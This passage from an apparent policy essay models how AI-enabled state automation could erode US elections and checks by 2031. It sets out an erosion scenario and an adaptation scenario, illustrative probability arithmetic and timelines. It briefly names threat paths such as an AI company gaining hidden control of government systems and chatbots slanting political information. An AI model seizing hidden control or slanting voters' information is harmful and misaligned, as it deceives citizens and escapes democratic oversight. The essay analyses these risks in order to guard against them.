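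After the opposition wins the House, the president's allies use AI to produce thousands of pages of plausible fraud claims about 15 close races. Courts can't check them all before the new House meets in January. The House clerk, whom the outgoing majority chose, leaves the 15 winners off the list of members, so the opposition loses its majority. The Supreme Court orders the clerk to add them, and the government helps him refuse.

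The last step is the hardest to believe because most of the state officials, police and soldiers involved would have to comply, and AI does little to explain why they would. State officials run American elections and would certify the real winners. The police and soldiers who might have to keep the 15 out of the Capitol are still people, and many could refuse.

There would be evidence against the scenario well before 2031 if agencies published their selection rules in 2028, if a court obtained them within a few months of a lawsuit, or if a random sample of tax returns showed that opposition donors were no more likely than similar taxpayers to be audited. If the 15 winners took their seats in January 2031, the scenario would be wrong.

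The fall in the labour share contributes almost nothing to this outcome. The president could have done the same things if it had stayed at 58%, because they depended on his needing fewer officials, not on the economy having fewer workers.

### A scenario of adaptation

A hopeful scenario needs an equally demanding end state, because avoiding disaster could be luck. In this scenario, at least one court order has corrected a harmful automated rule within six months for everyone the rule affected, not only the person who sued. The court backlog is below its 2026 level by the end of 2031, and the winners of the 2028 and 2030 elections have all taken office.

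| Year | Labour share | Federal revenue from work | Court backlog | Legislative / judicial checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58% | 67% | 100 | 0.61 / 0.84 |
| 2027 | 58% | 67% | 110 | 0.68 / 0.84 |
| 2028 | 57% | 66% | 120 | 0.68 / 0.84 |
| 2029 | 57% | 66% | 115 | 0.70 / 0.86 |
| 2030 | 56% | 65% | 105 | 0.73 / 0.87 |
| 2031 | 56% | 65% | 95 | 0.76 / 0.88 |

Here too, agencies begin to automate audits and reviews in 2027. A benefits system then wrongly stops payments to veterans, a group that neither party wants to offend. In 2028 Congress adds a short clause to a spending bill that the president can't easily veto. The clause requires agencies to publish their selection rules, log every change and let an independent office recheck a random sample of decisions. The same bill pays for more court staff, and courts introduce short forms for common claims.

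The new president still tries to direct audits at his critics in 2030. The change appears in the log within weeks, and a judge blocks it for all taxpayers. The president complies because his party faces an election in November and some of its donors are also under audit.

This scenario could fail if Congress required the log but gave nobody the money to read it, or if agencies claimed a national security exemption for their most important systems. A backlog above 130 at the end of 2029 would suggest that the court reforms weren't working. If no law or court order gave outsiders access to selection rules by the end of 2028, the rest of the scenario would have little support.

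Early changes in the legislative score or the backlog should hardly affect anyone's forecast, because the score is the same in both scenarios until the end of 2028 and the backlog grows in both. Discovering that the selection rules are secretly controlled would be far more informative. Suppose someone gives erosion a 5% chance and thinks such secrecy is three times as likely if erosion is under way as if it isn't. On discovering the secrecy, that person should raise the estimate to about 14%.

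### Multiplying the steps

The erosion scenario depends on four steps. These probabilities are invented to show how they combine:

- Agencies let AI choose most enforcement cases by 2029: 0.5
- One office gains secret control of the selection rules: 0.4
- Congress and the courts fail to stop it before the 2030 election: 0.4
- Officials fail to prevent the government from blocking the new majority: 0.3

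Multiplying them gives 2.4%, but that is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A president who controls audits can threaten the legislators and officials who would otherwise resist him. If the first two steps raise the last two probabilities to 0.7 each, the result is 9.8%, about four times as high.

Early steps can also make later ones less likely. News of the secret control of audits might leak and unite the president's opponents, who would then watch the election closely. If that lowered the last two probabilities to 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of the whole sequence would be only 0.4%. The long-run record is consistent with either possibility. Most serious democratic declines have ended in breakdown, but Brazil and Poland reversed theirs in time.

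The total risk also depends on how many paths lead to the same outcome. A president could misuse automated agencies, an AI company could gain hidden control of government systems, or a security service could use AI to disable the opposition. Suppose there are four such paths, each with a 2.4% chance and independent of the others. The chance that at least one leads to a breakdown is

1 − (1 − 0.024)^4 ≈ 9.3%

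If the four paths depend on the same weaknesses, they would tend to succeed or fail together and the total would be lower, falling to 2.4% if they always did. If the paths are independent, ruling one out would cut the total from 9.3% to about 7%, so showing that a particular scenario is far-fetched doesn't remove most of the risk. Listing many versions of the same story doesn't raise the total much.

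### What could happen by 2031

Forecasts of the technology differ by decades. 80,000 Hours notes that several heads of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence within a few years. Hammond thought developers could use huge amounts of computing power to build a system indistinguishable from people on most tasks by 2029. The survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites points to 2047. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades even if the systems improve quickly.

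There is less disagreement about how soon governments could do without taxes on their citizens' work. Even the scenarios with rapid AI progress put this after 2031. In the 80,000 Hours story, AI companies don't provide most federal revenue until 2032, and Hammond places the fall in tax revenue between 2032 and 2035. For work to supply less than half of federal revenue at present tax rates, the labour share would have to fall from 58% to about 40%, which is about 3.5 points a year over five years. The previous fall, of about six points, took decades.

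Most people are therefore very unlikely to lose their economic leverage by 2031, though workers in particular jobs could lose theirs. Armies will probably still need many people too. Hammond doesn't expect general-purpose robots until 2036 to 2039. A breakthrough in AI research before 2030 could bring these dates forward, but governments would still have to buy the new systems, test them and persuade their officers to accept them.

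Other mechanisms could take effect well within five years, because they don't require AI to replace most workers. Courts and agencies are already receiving more claims, police can already use AI against protests, and popular chatbots could slant political information in any election from now on. A government could also use today's error-prone systems to choose whom to audit or investigate.

Even if AI progress slowed sharply, these nearer risks would remain, since they depend mostly on existing tools and on who controls them. Faster progress would most affect how many officials a government needs. Agencies could track this by publishing each year how many enforcement decisions a person made, how many a person only approved, and how many people could have stopped each system.
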